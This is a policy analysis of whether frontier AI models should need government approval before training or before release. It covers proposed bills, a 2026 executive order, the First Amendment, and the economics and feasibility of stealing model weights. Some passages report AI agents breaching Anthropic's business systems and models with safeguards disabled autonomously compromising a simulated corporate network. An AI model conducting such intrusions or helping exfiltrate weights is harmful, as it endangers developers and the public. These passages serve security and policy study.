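It is unclear from the reports whether a company would need permission for each training run. Wilkins describes a permit to work on advanced AI. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that companies would submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, mentions only the approval before deployment. These accounts are compatible if the charter licenses the company, the plans notify officials of each project, and only deployment needs separate approval. A company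 with a charter might then be able to start a training run without waiting for approval.

The ban on superintelligence would require harder judgments. As Stan describes it, the bill covers systems that beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, as well as systems able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, set a lower bar, including systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks or that someone could easily modify to do so. Under either definition, officials who wanted to stop a prohibited system before training would have to predict its capabilities.

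There is also some uncertainty about systems that show warning signs. Roll Call reports that the bill would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive humans, modify their own functions or help someone design weapons of mass destruction. Stan describes self-modification only as a sign to watch. The difference matters because a strict ban on systems that can deceive people might cover many models that a release regulator would otherwise approve with safeguards.

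The Sanders and Casar bill reverses the order that Salvador suggested. A delay in setting up the second stage of a phased system leaves training unreviewed, whereas a delay in setting up the bill's department prolongs the pause. Developers would then have a strong reason to want a working regulator quickly. But anyone who wanted to stop advanced AI altogether could try to keep the department short of money or staff.

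According to Roll Call, Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the government to seek such agreements, but the domestic pause would not depend on them. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but called for "a more measured approach".

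In September, Cappelletti considered the bill unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. By November 11, after the Democrats' election victory, Wilkins reported that it was gaining support, though it was unclear whether more moderate Democrats would back it.

### Examiners instead of a veto

A lighter version of early review would let developers start training without permission while officials or independent examiners watch. The developer would notify the regulator of a planned run, and examiners would work inside the company with access to checkpoints, security systems and staff. The SAFE AI Act's system of embedded evaluators is similar. Lorica notes that Anthropic has started giving researchers from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access similar to an employee's.

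Examiners have an advantage over a board that approves a plan because they can see what happens when the plan changes. They can look at an unexpected test result in the week it appears instead of having to predict it months ahead. They could also gather the training records officials would later need for release review.

It is difficult to decide what power examiners should have when they find something alarming. If they can only report it, the developer may keep training while officials decide what to do. If they can stop the run, the developer needs their continued consent to train, which would be approval regulation in practice. A middle course would let examiners pause a run for a few days while a more senior official or a court considered the evidence.

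Finding suitable examiners would also be hard. Lorica expects government agencies to struggle to hire enough people who understand frontier systems. Private testing firms could help, but he points to the credit rating agencies that, before the financial crisis, gave top grades to shaky mortgage-backed securities while taking payment from the banks selling them. He would prefer something like Underwriters Laboratories, which has independent standards and a long tradition of testing how products fail.

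### The reply from supporters of phasing

Supporters of phasing can accept most of these arguments and still oppose a veto over training in the first phase. A law could require notice, records and good security from the day it took effect, without making developers wait for permission to train a model. The table compares these duties with training approval.

| Benefit of early review | Duty that could provide it | What a veto would add |
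|---|---|---|
| Officials know which models exist | Notify the regulator before each covered run | Little, since a developer that hides a run evades both rules |
| Officials can trace a model's origin | Keep training records and submit checkpoints | Little, if inspectors can visit during the run |
| Officials can prepare for release review | Submit plans and forecasts before training | Little, unless developers submit poor plans |
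| Training sites are secure | Meet a security standard and allow inspections | Power to keep a run from starting at an insecure site |
| Officials can object before the developer spends its money | Consult the regulator early | Power to make the objection binding |

Lorica's views suggest that such duties could win support from people wary of regulation. He thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely and would rely on existing laws by default. Yet he finds security requirements for training the least controversial of the proposals he reviews. He would also require developers to monitor for unauthorized activity by AI agents, report serious incidents involving internal models and regularly reassess their security. He considers these measures more practical and enforceable than some broader limits on development.

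Supporters of early review can respond that a duty is easier to neglect than a requirement to get permission. *Certified Safe* recommends that any regime consider approval gates, because they encourage transparency and compliance. A developer that needs approval before it can start has a reason to send complete information promptly, while a developer that only has to file a notice can send a vague one and begin.

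But release approval could make the duties harder to neglect. The law could bar the regulator from considering a model for release unless the developer had given notice on time, kept proper records and passed its security inspections. A developer that ignored these duties would risk being unable to sell a model that had cost a billion dollars to train, so in this case the sunk cost would strengthen the regulator's position.

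This threat would have little effect on a company that planned to keep its best model for in-house research. If the law counted in-house use as release, the company would still need approval, but officials would find a breach much harder to detect than an unauthorized public launch. The case for a veto over training is therefore strongest for models that their developers never intend to sell. For models they do intend to sell, the main remaining gap is security, because a refusal at release can't prevent theft during training. A law could address that more narrowly by requiring certification of the data center before the run, without requiring officials to approve the model itself.

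## The case for never reviewing training

Opponents of training approval disagree about release approval. Some would accept a law that requires permission to release a model but not to train one. Others reject a government veto at either point, so they would oppose a phased law from the start.

The position that regulators should never review training appears mostly in proposals that have no training stage, such as Sexton's memo for Third Way. The argument for stopping at release would combine two familiar points: officials can test a finished model, and duties to notify the regulator, keep records and secure the site can cover the months before then. Critics who reject approval altogether have written more, but almost entirely about release. Some of their objections are stronger when applied to training, and others are weaker.

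### Objections to any government veto

The recent American debate began with Mythos, an Anthropic model announced in April 2026 that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, then said the administration was studying an order that would require developers to prove advanced AI safe before release, and compared the idea to the FDA's review of drugs.

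Castro's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, published in May by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, responds to that idea. Castro accepts that the cybersecurity risks are real, but he regards a model as an information product, closer to software or publishing than to a pill. He points out that American law generally punishes harmful speech afterward instead of requiring permission in advance.

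He also fears that officials would use a veto for political ends. Loesel (2026) shares this fear in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, written for the James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank. If officials can hold up a product, they can ask for concessions that have little to do with safety. Loesel imagines officials first requiring that a model not help users build cyberweapons. A later administration might then require the company to explain why its model disagrees with federal policy. Castro thinks Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War would have gone very differently if the government could easily have held up all the company's commercial releases.

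An official who wants a concession from a developer has more leverage after training, because the developer has already spent the money. But outsiders would find it harder to detect abuse before training, because independent experts would have no model to test and could only argue about a forecast. If an official blocks a release for a bad reason, experts can test the model and say so. Written standards and a right of appeal would limit officials' leverage at both points, though a court would have better evidence at release.

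Castro's other main worry is that approval would take too long. Developers often release new models within months, while the FAA takes years to review a new aircraft. American companies would bear the cost of approval while foreign ones would face fewer constraints, and anyone could still download foreign open-weight models.

This objection is stronger against training approval than against release approval. Congress could require approval for every model sold in the United States, wherever it was trained, so American and foreign sellers would face the same rule. It has no comparable way to make a Chinese laboratory seek approval for a training run in China. But foreign rivals can also catch up by stealing American model weights, so making security a condition of training approval could protect the lead that Castro wants to keep.

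Both critics would rather have developers cooperate with CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office. Loesel notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have made models available for testing before release since 2024, and that in May 2026 many other leading developers agreed to do the same. He likes a suggestion from the policy writers Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier that developers share any model with materially new capabilities a few weeks before public release. This would require no new law. Castro wants Congress to give CAISI more money.

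Cooperation may produce better information than a veto, because engineers are likely to talk more openly about a model's faults to people who cannot block it. A developer can stop cooperating, though. CAISI could also offer security inspections during training, but the developer with the worst security might be the least willing to let inspectors in.

### A voluntary review that was hard to refuse

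Executive Order 14409, issued on June 2, is, as written, close to what these critics recommended. It directs agencies to build a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may ask whether a model still under development qualifies, give the government early access to it, and help choose the trusted partners that will also get early access.

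Section 3(c) of the order says that nothing in the section "shall be construed to authorize" mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for the development, publication, release or distribution of AI models. So the order creates no veto over training or release, but it does not prevent Congress from creating one, and it leaves officials free to use powers they have under other laws. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reads the order more broadly, as ruling out an FDA for AI. The administration may not have given up much by including the disclaimer. An article in Just Security argues that it could not lawfully have set up a licensing system without an existing statute to rely on or a new one from Congress.

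Ten days after the executive order, the Commerce Department issued an export control order against Fable 5 that also covered Mythos. On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. OpenAI said it did not think this kind of process should become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* sets out this sequence and concludes that the scheme is voluntary in name only. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached a similar view in June.

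Constantin (2026) reported on August 3, in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, that officials had finished the review framework but would not publish it, and that its benchmarks and thresholds were classified. Representatives of more than ten companies went to the White House the next day to go over it. According to 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, the framework covers only closed models, not those with open weights. It was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was unclear which models it covered.

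Even a voluntary review can miss risks. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists three possible reasons: major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might cover too few models, or the review might be too short to find the risks.

The administration has kept to voluntary measures since. In late September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a joint commitment to internal controls and independent audits. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump called the commitment "morally binding", that nobody announced a way to enforce it, and that he continued to oppose legislation.

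These events weaken the claim that the country can keep politics out of AI releases by refusing to pass an approval law. Officials gained a good deal of leverage without one, and companies had no published standard to rely on. Castro warns that formal approval would create uncertainty, but Axios' *AI+ Government* found major uncertainty in June under case-by-case intervention. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to replace this approach with a clear statute. Under it, the executive branch could restrict a model temporarily but would have to disclose the restriction, and companies could challenge it in court. Castro and Loesel could reply that the summer's events show how officials behave once they have power over releases, and that a statute would make that power permanent.

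The export controls and the request to OpenAI both concerned access to finished models. The administration has offered developers help with preventing theft instead of requiring them to get permission. According to the Congressional Research Service, a June 5 national security memorandum directs defense, energy and intelligence officials to work with industry on securing data centers and advanced AI.

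### The fear that a first stage will grow

Loesel also argues that government chokepoints expand if left unchecked. His main example is China. By his account, the government in 2022 required internet platforms to register their algorithms, and in 2023 it added security assessments and registration for public generative AI services. Regulators then began to withhold approval until they were satisfied with a model's safety and ideology, so a registration rule became a licensing system.

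For people who accept release approval but oppose training approval, a phased law has a particular problem, because its supporters announce the expansion in advance. Such a person should oppose the first stage if

(increase in the probability of training approval) × (net cost of training approval) > net benefit of release approval

If, to use invented figures, opponents of training approval value release approval at $100 million a year and expect training approval to do $400 million a year of net harm, they should oppose release approval if it raises the chance of training approval by more than 25 percentage points. A law that scheduled training approval for a fixed date would probably raise the chance by more than that. A law requiring only release approval might not, partly because a serious theft could lead Congress to require training approval anyway.

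The calculation depends on the belief that training approval does net harm. Anyone who expects it to do good will count growth toward it as a benefit, so fear of that growth cannot show whether training approval is a good idea. The fear only gives people who already oppose training approval a reason to start fighting it earlier.

There is some evidence that first steps in regulation lead to more. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reported that, on the day of Executive Order 14409, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI and Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation urged Congress to make its protections mandatory. The NYU Stern Center thinks the order's benchmark for dangerous capabilities is groundwork that a workable mandatory system would need. But in China, as in the United States last summer, officials made more demands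 at the point of release, and neither case shows control moving back to training. The 1962 expansion of the FDA's powers is a closer match because it reached back to clinical trials, but it followed a disaster and needed a vote in Congress, so it's hard to describe as drift.

Rules can also be rescinded or weakened. According to Loesel's article, President Trump rescinded the Biden order on AI within hours of returning to office. Reports cited by TechTarget say an early draft of Executive Order 14409 gave the government up to 90 days to review a model, and the final version allowed 30.

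An American agency would also struggle to add training approval on its own initiative. In *Governing AI R&D*, a study of the lawsuits that AI regulation might provoke, Mark and Scher (2025) explain that courts now expect clear authority from Congress before an agency decides a question of major economic or political significance. They have no doubt that AI approval is such a question. Courts have also stopped deferring to agencies' own readings of their powers. If a statute mentioned only release, a developer could probably win a lawsuit against an agency that began requiring approval for training. This should reassure people who want only release review. It also means supporters of phasing would need to write training review into the original law or win a second vote later.

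Congress could further reassure opponents by requiring that second vote or by setting an expiry date for release approval. Either measure would make training approval less certain, so the bill would lose some support among people who want training approval.

### How well approval fits AI

Carpenter and Ezell raise a different doubt. They ask whether the conditions that let the FDA do its job also exist in AI, and find that several are missing or not yet in place. They call this an empirical question, warn against taking their analysis as "an impossibility result", and do not judge whether approval is the best policy even for medicines. They also expect that experience with other AI rules and better tests could remove some of the obstacles.

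One obstacle is that a frontier model is hard to define as a product. A drug regulator deals with a single molecule, and it can combine evidence from thousands of patients because they all took the same thing. Companies along the distribution chain can alter an AI model by fine-tuning it or by building it into software that lets it use tools and take actions. Each change may alter the risks, so officials would have to decide when a modified model needs a new approval and whether old test results still apply to it. These companies may also lack the money, skill and inside information to test their versions properly.

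The difficulty of defining which changes to a model need approval counts more against release approval, because most changes happen after the developer has trained the model. A large training run is easier to define because it has one developer, a known site and a planned amount of computation. But developers keep training models after the main run, so a law on training approval must also specify which training it covers. If it covers only the main run, a developer can shift more of its work to later stages, but if it covers every later round, officials may have to approve hundreds of small projects.

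Another obstacle is deep uncertainty about harm. Drug regulators know roughly what can go wrong, such as liver damage, and have established ways to measure it and estimate its likelihood. With AI, officials may be able to name a danger but not estimate its probability, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. They may also fail to think of the danger at all. Carpenter and Ezell compare red teaming to bank stress tests from before the 2008 financial crisis. Those tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Models may also behave better in a test than in use.

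Uncertainty is a stronger argument against training approval than against release approval, because officials reviewing a training plan would have only scenarios to go on, and it is easy to imagine a terrible one. Carpenter and Ezell warn against rules that would impose the most restrictive response just because somebody can describe the end of the world. Officials would be more tempted to respond that way to a training plan than to a finished model with test results.

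Supporters of training approval can answer that uncertainty also makes waiting unwise, because an unforeseen danger might appear during training. That possibility is a better reason to monitor a run closely than to require approval before it starts.

Carpenter and Ezell also mention that AI risks may be transmissible. A bad medicine mainly harms the people who take it, and a recall can limit the damage. If a thief or the developer puts a model's weights online, strangers can copy them indefinitely, and withdrawing the official version would not help. This counts against relying on a regulator's power to correct a mistaken release. It doesn't count against training approval in the same way, since training approval is mainly supposed to prevent the first unauthorized copy. It would be a reason to reject approval entirely only if dangerous models were bound to spread anyway, which is close to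 Castro's view of foreign open-weight models.

Approval rules would also be easier to enforce at the earlier approval point. A small company that modifies a model may escape notice, but Carpenter and Ezell think computing providers could detect a frontier training run. Their evidence from drug regulation also suggests that officials should ask for what they want before they give approval. Drug companies committed to 85 studies of medicines approved in 2008 but had completed only 26 of them five years later.

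### The First Amendment

Castro's comparison with publishing raises a question under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which stop speech before it happens. The Supreme Court has never decided whether software or AI-generated text counts as speech, so Mark and Scher reason from older cases and expect different answers for different parts of a model.

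Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used in training, because people write, read and discuss them. Their main precedent is a 1990s case in which Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule requiring a license to export an encryption program he had written as an academic project. A district court treated the program as speech. Mark and Scher think weights are different, because nobody reads trillions of numbers to learn what another person thinks, and the numbers are instructions to a machine, like compiled code. The appeals court in Bernstein's case did not extend protection to compiled code.

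The law probably protects the model's outputs as the speech of the person who uses the model to write. Listeners also have a right to receive information. Mark and Scher doubt that courts would treat the model as a speaker with its own rights.

A court's ruling on an approval law would depend on the kind of restraint the law imposed. To ban publication outright, the government must show that the speech would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. It failed to show this in 1971, when it tried to stop the *New York Times* from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1979 a district court blocked a magazine article about how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

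Courts are more lenient toward licensing if it comes with safeguards. The law must set clear standards and require prompt decisions, companies must be able to go to court, and the government must bear the burden of justifying a refusal. Mark and Scher classify release approval as licensing and expect a carefully written law to survive a court challenge.

A court might still object to the tests. If officials check whether a model will explain how to make a biological weapon, they are judging the content of its text, and the government would have to show that it has a compelling reason and that the rule is narrowly drawn. Mark and Scher think the government could meet that standard. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on helping terrorist groups, even though the help was training in peaceful conflict resolution, without requiring proof of an imminent attack. So Castro is right that approval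 of publications is alien to American law, but courts have often upheld rules about what software does.

It is less clear whether a bar on training would be easier or harder to defend than a bar on release. In some ways it should be easier, because training produces weights, which have the weakest claim to protection. Nobody is using the model yet, so the rule does not silence a user or deprive a listener. A compute threshold also applies regardless of what the finished model might write.

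But refusing to allow training prevents the model from existing, which brings the refusal closer to an outright ban. Mark and Scher warn that moratoriums and bans on development come dangerously close to triggering the strictest First Amendment test, if the amendment protects AI at all. The temporary pause in the Sanders and Casar bill would therefore be more vulnerable to a legal challenge than a licensing system that was already running. The government would also find it harder to write clear standards for a model that nobody has built, or to justify a refusal with a forecast. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 would give it better evidence than it had when Mark and Scher wrote, but they involved existing models and do not prove what a planned one will do.

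How easily a refusal could be defended would probably depend on the reason for it. A rule that bars a developer from starting training until its data center is secure has nothing to do with what the model will say, so it may be easier to defend than release approval. A refusal based on officials' expectation that the model will be too capable may be harder to defend.

Mark and Scher also advise regulators to state what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. Otherwise, a company with permission to train a model might argue in court that it had also gained some right to release it.

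## Are frontier models already worth stealing?

Salvador would add training approval once models become "more salient targets of theft", but he does not define a salient target. A regulator could apply the condition by asking whether anyone capable of stealing a model's weights would gain enough to make the attempt worthwhile.

### A test for an attractive target

A thief comes out ahead, on average, if

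(chance of success) × (monthly advantage × months it lasts − cost of running the model) > cost of the attempt

The monthly advantage is how much more the stolen model is worth to the thief than the best model the thief could get another way, such as by downloading a free one, paying for access, or training its own on a rival's outputs. The cost of the attempt includes the risk of getting caught and of exposing hacking tools the thief could have used elsewhere. A model is an attractive target if the inequality holds for at least one attacker able to try.

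Suppose, with invented figures, that a stolen model would be worth $50 million a month more than the alternatives for six months, and that running it would cost $60 million. The copy would then be worth $240 million, and a thief with a 10% chance of success could justify spending up to $24 million on the attempt. If a free model caught up after two months, the limit would fall to $4 million.

This test measures only the thief's gain, whereas the break-even formula for training approval includes the damage to everyone. Protecting a model could therefore be justified before the model is worth much to a thief.

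Dollar figures are a poor measure of what a stolen model is worth to a government, since military and intelligence advantages have no market price. Stealing one may also cost a government less than it seems. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) points out that states develop hacking capabilities once and use them many times, so one more operation costs much less than developing the capability.

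### How far ahead frontier models are, and for how long

There is less reason to steal a closed model if a similarly capable open-weight model can be downloaded. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones in cyberattack skills. The gap was four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

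A gap in months can be roughly converted into a gap in ability. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes a February 2026 AISI estimate that the length of cyber tasks models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Task length here is the time human experts would need. At that pace, a model with a four-month lead can complete tasks 2^(4/4.7) = 1.8 times as long, and one with a seven-month lead can complete tasks 2.8 times as long.

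These averages can hide jumps in specific abilities. AISI cautions that its results do not predict whether open models will match the more recent gains of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. An attacker who wants a specific ability, such as breaking into a well-defended network without human help, may find that no open model has it.

How quickly free models catch up also affects when a thief should steal a model. If a thief copies a model two months before its release and free models catch up ten months after release, the thief has a year's advantage, a sixth of it before release. If free models catch up after four months, the advantage lasts six months, a third of it before release. Faster catch-up makes theft less rewarding overall but gives a thief more reason to act before release, the period training approval is meant to protect.

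### Running a stolen model, or copying it another way

According to RAND, a thief with the weights needs only enough computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which the thief might be able to infer from the weights. In 2024 RAND put the computing cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the fragments of words that a model processes. A billion tokens, or about 750 million words, would have cost less than $5,000. By comparison, training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million.

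Current models are larger, and a thief would need many advanced chips to run thousands of copies. This is a smaller obstacle for a government or a large technology company than for a criminal gang, which would probably have to rent the chips from someone who might ask what they were for.

Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, is an alternative to breaking in. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges.

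A company has less reason to steal a model's weights if it can reproduce much of what the model does by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. But distillation takes further training, and the copy may not match the original. Outsiders also cannot distill a model that the developer keeps to itself, so distillation does not make unreleased models less attractive to steal.

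A rival could also steal the methods behind a model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) describes these as techniques and know-how spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads. Someone can pass on a valuable method in a short conversation. But unlike someone who steals the weights, a thief with only the methods must still pay to train a model before using it.

### When a checkpoint becomes worth taking

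Early in a training run, a checkpoint is worse than models anyone can download. It also lacks the fine-tuning that makes a model useful. A thief would have to finish the training, which takes the chips and expertise that stealing a model is supposed to save.

A rough calculation shows when this changes. Salvador reports in *Certified Safe* that the computation used to train models had grown more than fourfold a year since 2017. If that pace holds, a frontier model from L months ago used a fraction 4^(−L/12) of the computation that goes into a new one. A new model passes that point partway through its own training:

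| Lag of free models | Share of the run completed when the checkpoint draws level |
|---|---|
| 4 months | 63% |
| 7 months | 45% |
| 10 months | 31% |

With a lag of four to seven months, checkpoints from a four-month training run would become worth stealing about six to ten weeks before the run ends.

The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Newer training methods get more out of the same computation, so a checkpoint may overtake the free models sooner. But developers usually make smaller adjustments to the network toward the end of a run, and some of the improvement comes only then. A thief would also have to do the fine-tuning, though that has usually cost much less than the main run.

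A checkpoint is also more valuable if the thief has enough chips and suitable data to continue the run, because even a half-trained model then saves half the cost of training. Once the main run is over, the developer already has a capable model, and every checkpoint from the reinforcement learning stage is close to a finished product. A developer that spends more of its time on this stage therefore has something worth stealing for longer.

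### Five levels of security

How hard a model is to steal depends on who is trying. RAND interviewed 32 experts, compiled 38 ways an attacker might get at a model's weights, and defined five security levels, each based on the strongest attacker it should stop. Each level includes the protections of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Example of an added protection |
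|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login and records of access |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights stay on servers, never on employees' own devices |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Staff can use the weights only through software that makes copying harder |
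| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies in their standard operations | Hardware limits how fast data can leave the storage system |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Weights sit on a completely isolated network, except those in use for customers |

SL4's limit on copying speed works because the weights are so large. A two-terabyte file would take about 44 hours to copy at 100 megabits per second, but about 185 days at one megabit per second. By then free models might have caught up. Some of RAND's experts called such limits very useful, while others argued that they would be ineffective and seriously interfere with legitimate work.

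In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible with the technology of the time. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) aims to make it possible by 2028 or 2029, starting with the buildings, hardware and staff that take years to prepare.

Estimates of the leading developers' security levels come from outsiders. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, judged that most were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, that a few might have started on parts of SL4, and that some were much further behind. Thiergart, who co-leads a task force trying to make SL5 available to American developers, stressed that none of this information was public.

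*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a more recent assessment from after April 2026, puts the leading developers at roughly SL3. It credits Anthropic with some SL4 measures, including a rule that only approved programs may run. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave, but it does this through its network, while SL4 requires the limit to be in hardware.

If these estimates are right, developers' security has improved since 2025, but they remain vulnerable to capable governments. SL3 is not designed to stop even a standard operation by a leading intelligence agency, and RAND thinks the top cyber powers can carry out more than a hundred such operations a year.

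### What attackers have taken so far

Model weights have leaked before. RAND cites a Meta model that appeared online in 2023 and a Mistral model whose leak the company's chief executive confirmed in January 2024, and it considers at least one of them to have been among the best models at the time. Both companies had already shared these models with selected outsiders, so the leaks show how hard it is to recover weights once they spread, but they are weak evidence of how well a developer can guard a model it has shared with nobody.

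Several other incidents involved secrets or access without any known loss of weights. Thiergart mentions an engineer who left Google with more than 500 documents about chip design. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023 and obtained information about its technology. In April 2026 an unauthorized group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic began its limited release. This was serious because the model is so good at hacking, but the group could use it only through Anthropic's own systems, so Anthropic could cut off the access, which it couldn't do with a stolen copy.

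In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on a charge of using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations (Department of Justice, *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI staff had found a recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room, where meetings often covered unpublished research and product plans. OpenAI said it had "no indications" that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data (Tucker, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*, 2026).

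A hidden microphone could pick up know-how that someone can convey in a short conversation, but not terabytes of weights. If the allegation is true, the case is evidence that OpenAI's secrets are an attractive target, but only indirect evidence about its weights. The complaint does not include the engineer's reason for wanting the recordings.

The same month, a security startup called Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems. The agents reached meeting notes, salary details and internal chats about advanced models. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that they got in through third-party software in under 12 hours. The Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网) covered the dispute that followed in *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026).

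Anthropic replied that Cathedral had first spent several days failing to break into software Anthropic had built itself. It said the researchers had not reached model weights, the code of its AI systems or customers' conversations with its models. Its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic cut off access that day. It also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications and breaking the rules of its bug bounty program, which invites outsiders to look for flaws. Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to an absolute minimum.

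Both sides may be right about different things. Anthropic's account suggests that its own software was harder to break into than its suppliers', which is reassuring about the security of the weights. But an intruder who can read internal chats may learn where the company stores the weights and which employees can use them. For this reason, RAND treats suppliers and employees as routes to the weights.

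### AI as the attacker

RAND published its levels in 2024, when a sophisticated attack needed skilled people. AISI has since tested whether AI models can replace those people. It spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network, with the security firm SpecterOps. The network follows many recommended security practices and has no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported the results:

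| OpenAI model | Completed runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the test "to hold for a lot longer". AISI also said the results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet its Critical threshold for cyber capability.

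The test conditions helped the models. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what the public versions would do. Nobody was defending the network during the attacks, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. A leading AI developer has security staff who watch for intruders, and its weights should be harder to reach than an ordinary company's files.

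Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found clearer limits in another set of tests. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39% of challenges rated Hard, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any rated Elite.

Still, the absence of safeguards makes the AISI results especially relevant to theft. Someone who holds a model's weights can remove its safeguards and run it where the developer cannot see. For a released model, these abilities are much of what a thief gains over a paying customer. GPT-5.6 Sol had no successes and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run, which gives some idea of what a thief would have gained by stealing Astra instead of Sol.

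AI also changes the other side of the test by making theft attempts cheaper. A run like GPT-6.2 Astra's costs $168, so a million dollars would pay for almost 6,000 of them. If each had an independent 0.1% chance of success against a real developer, at least one would almost certainly succeed. Real attempts are not independent, since a defender who notices one attack can block others like it, but a patient attacker can now afford many more attempts than before.

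This weakens the estimate that developers are at SL3. Each of RAND's levels is a goal defined by the attackers it should stop, and the protections listed under it are what experts in 2024 thought would be enough. RAND expected these lists to need updating. A developer could have every protection listed for SL3 and still be breached by a criminal gang using a model like GPT-6.2 Astra.

Defenders can use the same models. OpenAI said it used its own to work out where the hidden recorder had come from. A developer can also use its newest model to look for weaknesses before anyone outside has access to it, an advantage few other companies have. A successful theft would narrow that advantage, and the thief could use the stolen model to try to steal the next one.

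### Whether the condition has been met

Frontier models are probably already worth stealing for the most capable governments. The newest models can do things that earlier ones could not, and a lead of several months is long enough to be useful. Running a stolen model also costs far less than training one. A government cannot download or distill a model that the developer has not released, and the developer's security probably could not stop a determined intelligence agency.

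The answer is less clear for criminals. SL3 security is meant to stop them, they may lack the chips to run a frontier model at scale, and cheap open models already meet many of their needs. AI-assisted attacks could change this quickly.

The condition also holds only for finished models awaiting release, models in reinforcement learning, and checkpoints from perhaps the second half of the main run. An earlier checkpoint would mostly interest a government or company with enough chips to finish the training. None of this shows that requiring approval for training would reduce theft.

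None of the 2026 incidents described above involved a confirmed theft of weights. That may not mean frontier models are unattractive targets, because a theft could go undetected or unreported. RAND reports that advanced attackers usually stay hidden in a system for years, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public.

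Suppose that officials believe there is a probability p that a government has stolen a leading model, and that a theft would have become public by now with probability d. If they have heard of no theft, they should lower their estimate to

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Someone who starts with a 30% estimate that a frontier model has been stolen should lower it to about 8% after seeing no public theft if four out of five thefts become public, but only to about 28% if one in ten does. State operations are probably closer to the second case, so the lack of a public theft should barely change the estimate. A government that had stolen a model would have no reason to reveal it, since the developer might then improve its security before the next model was ready.

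## Would training approval prevent theft?

Training approval can prevent theft only through the security conditions attached to it. Its success therefore depends on whether officials require the right measures and the developer maintains them for as long as the weights are worth stealing.

### From a forecast to a security level

In *Certified Safe*, the developer's capability forecast determines which attackers the training site has to withstand. The training authorization lists the data centers that officials have certified to that level, and training anywhere else would break its terms.

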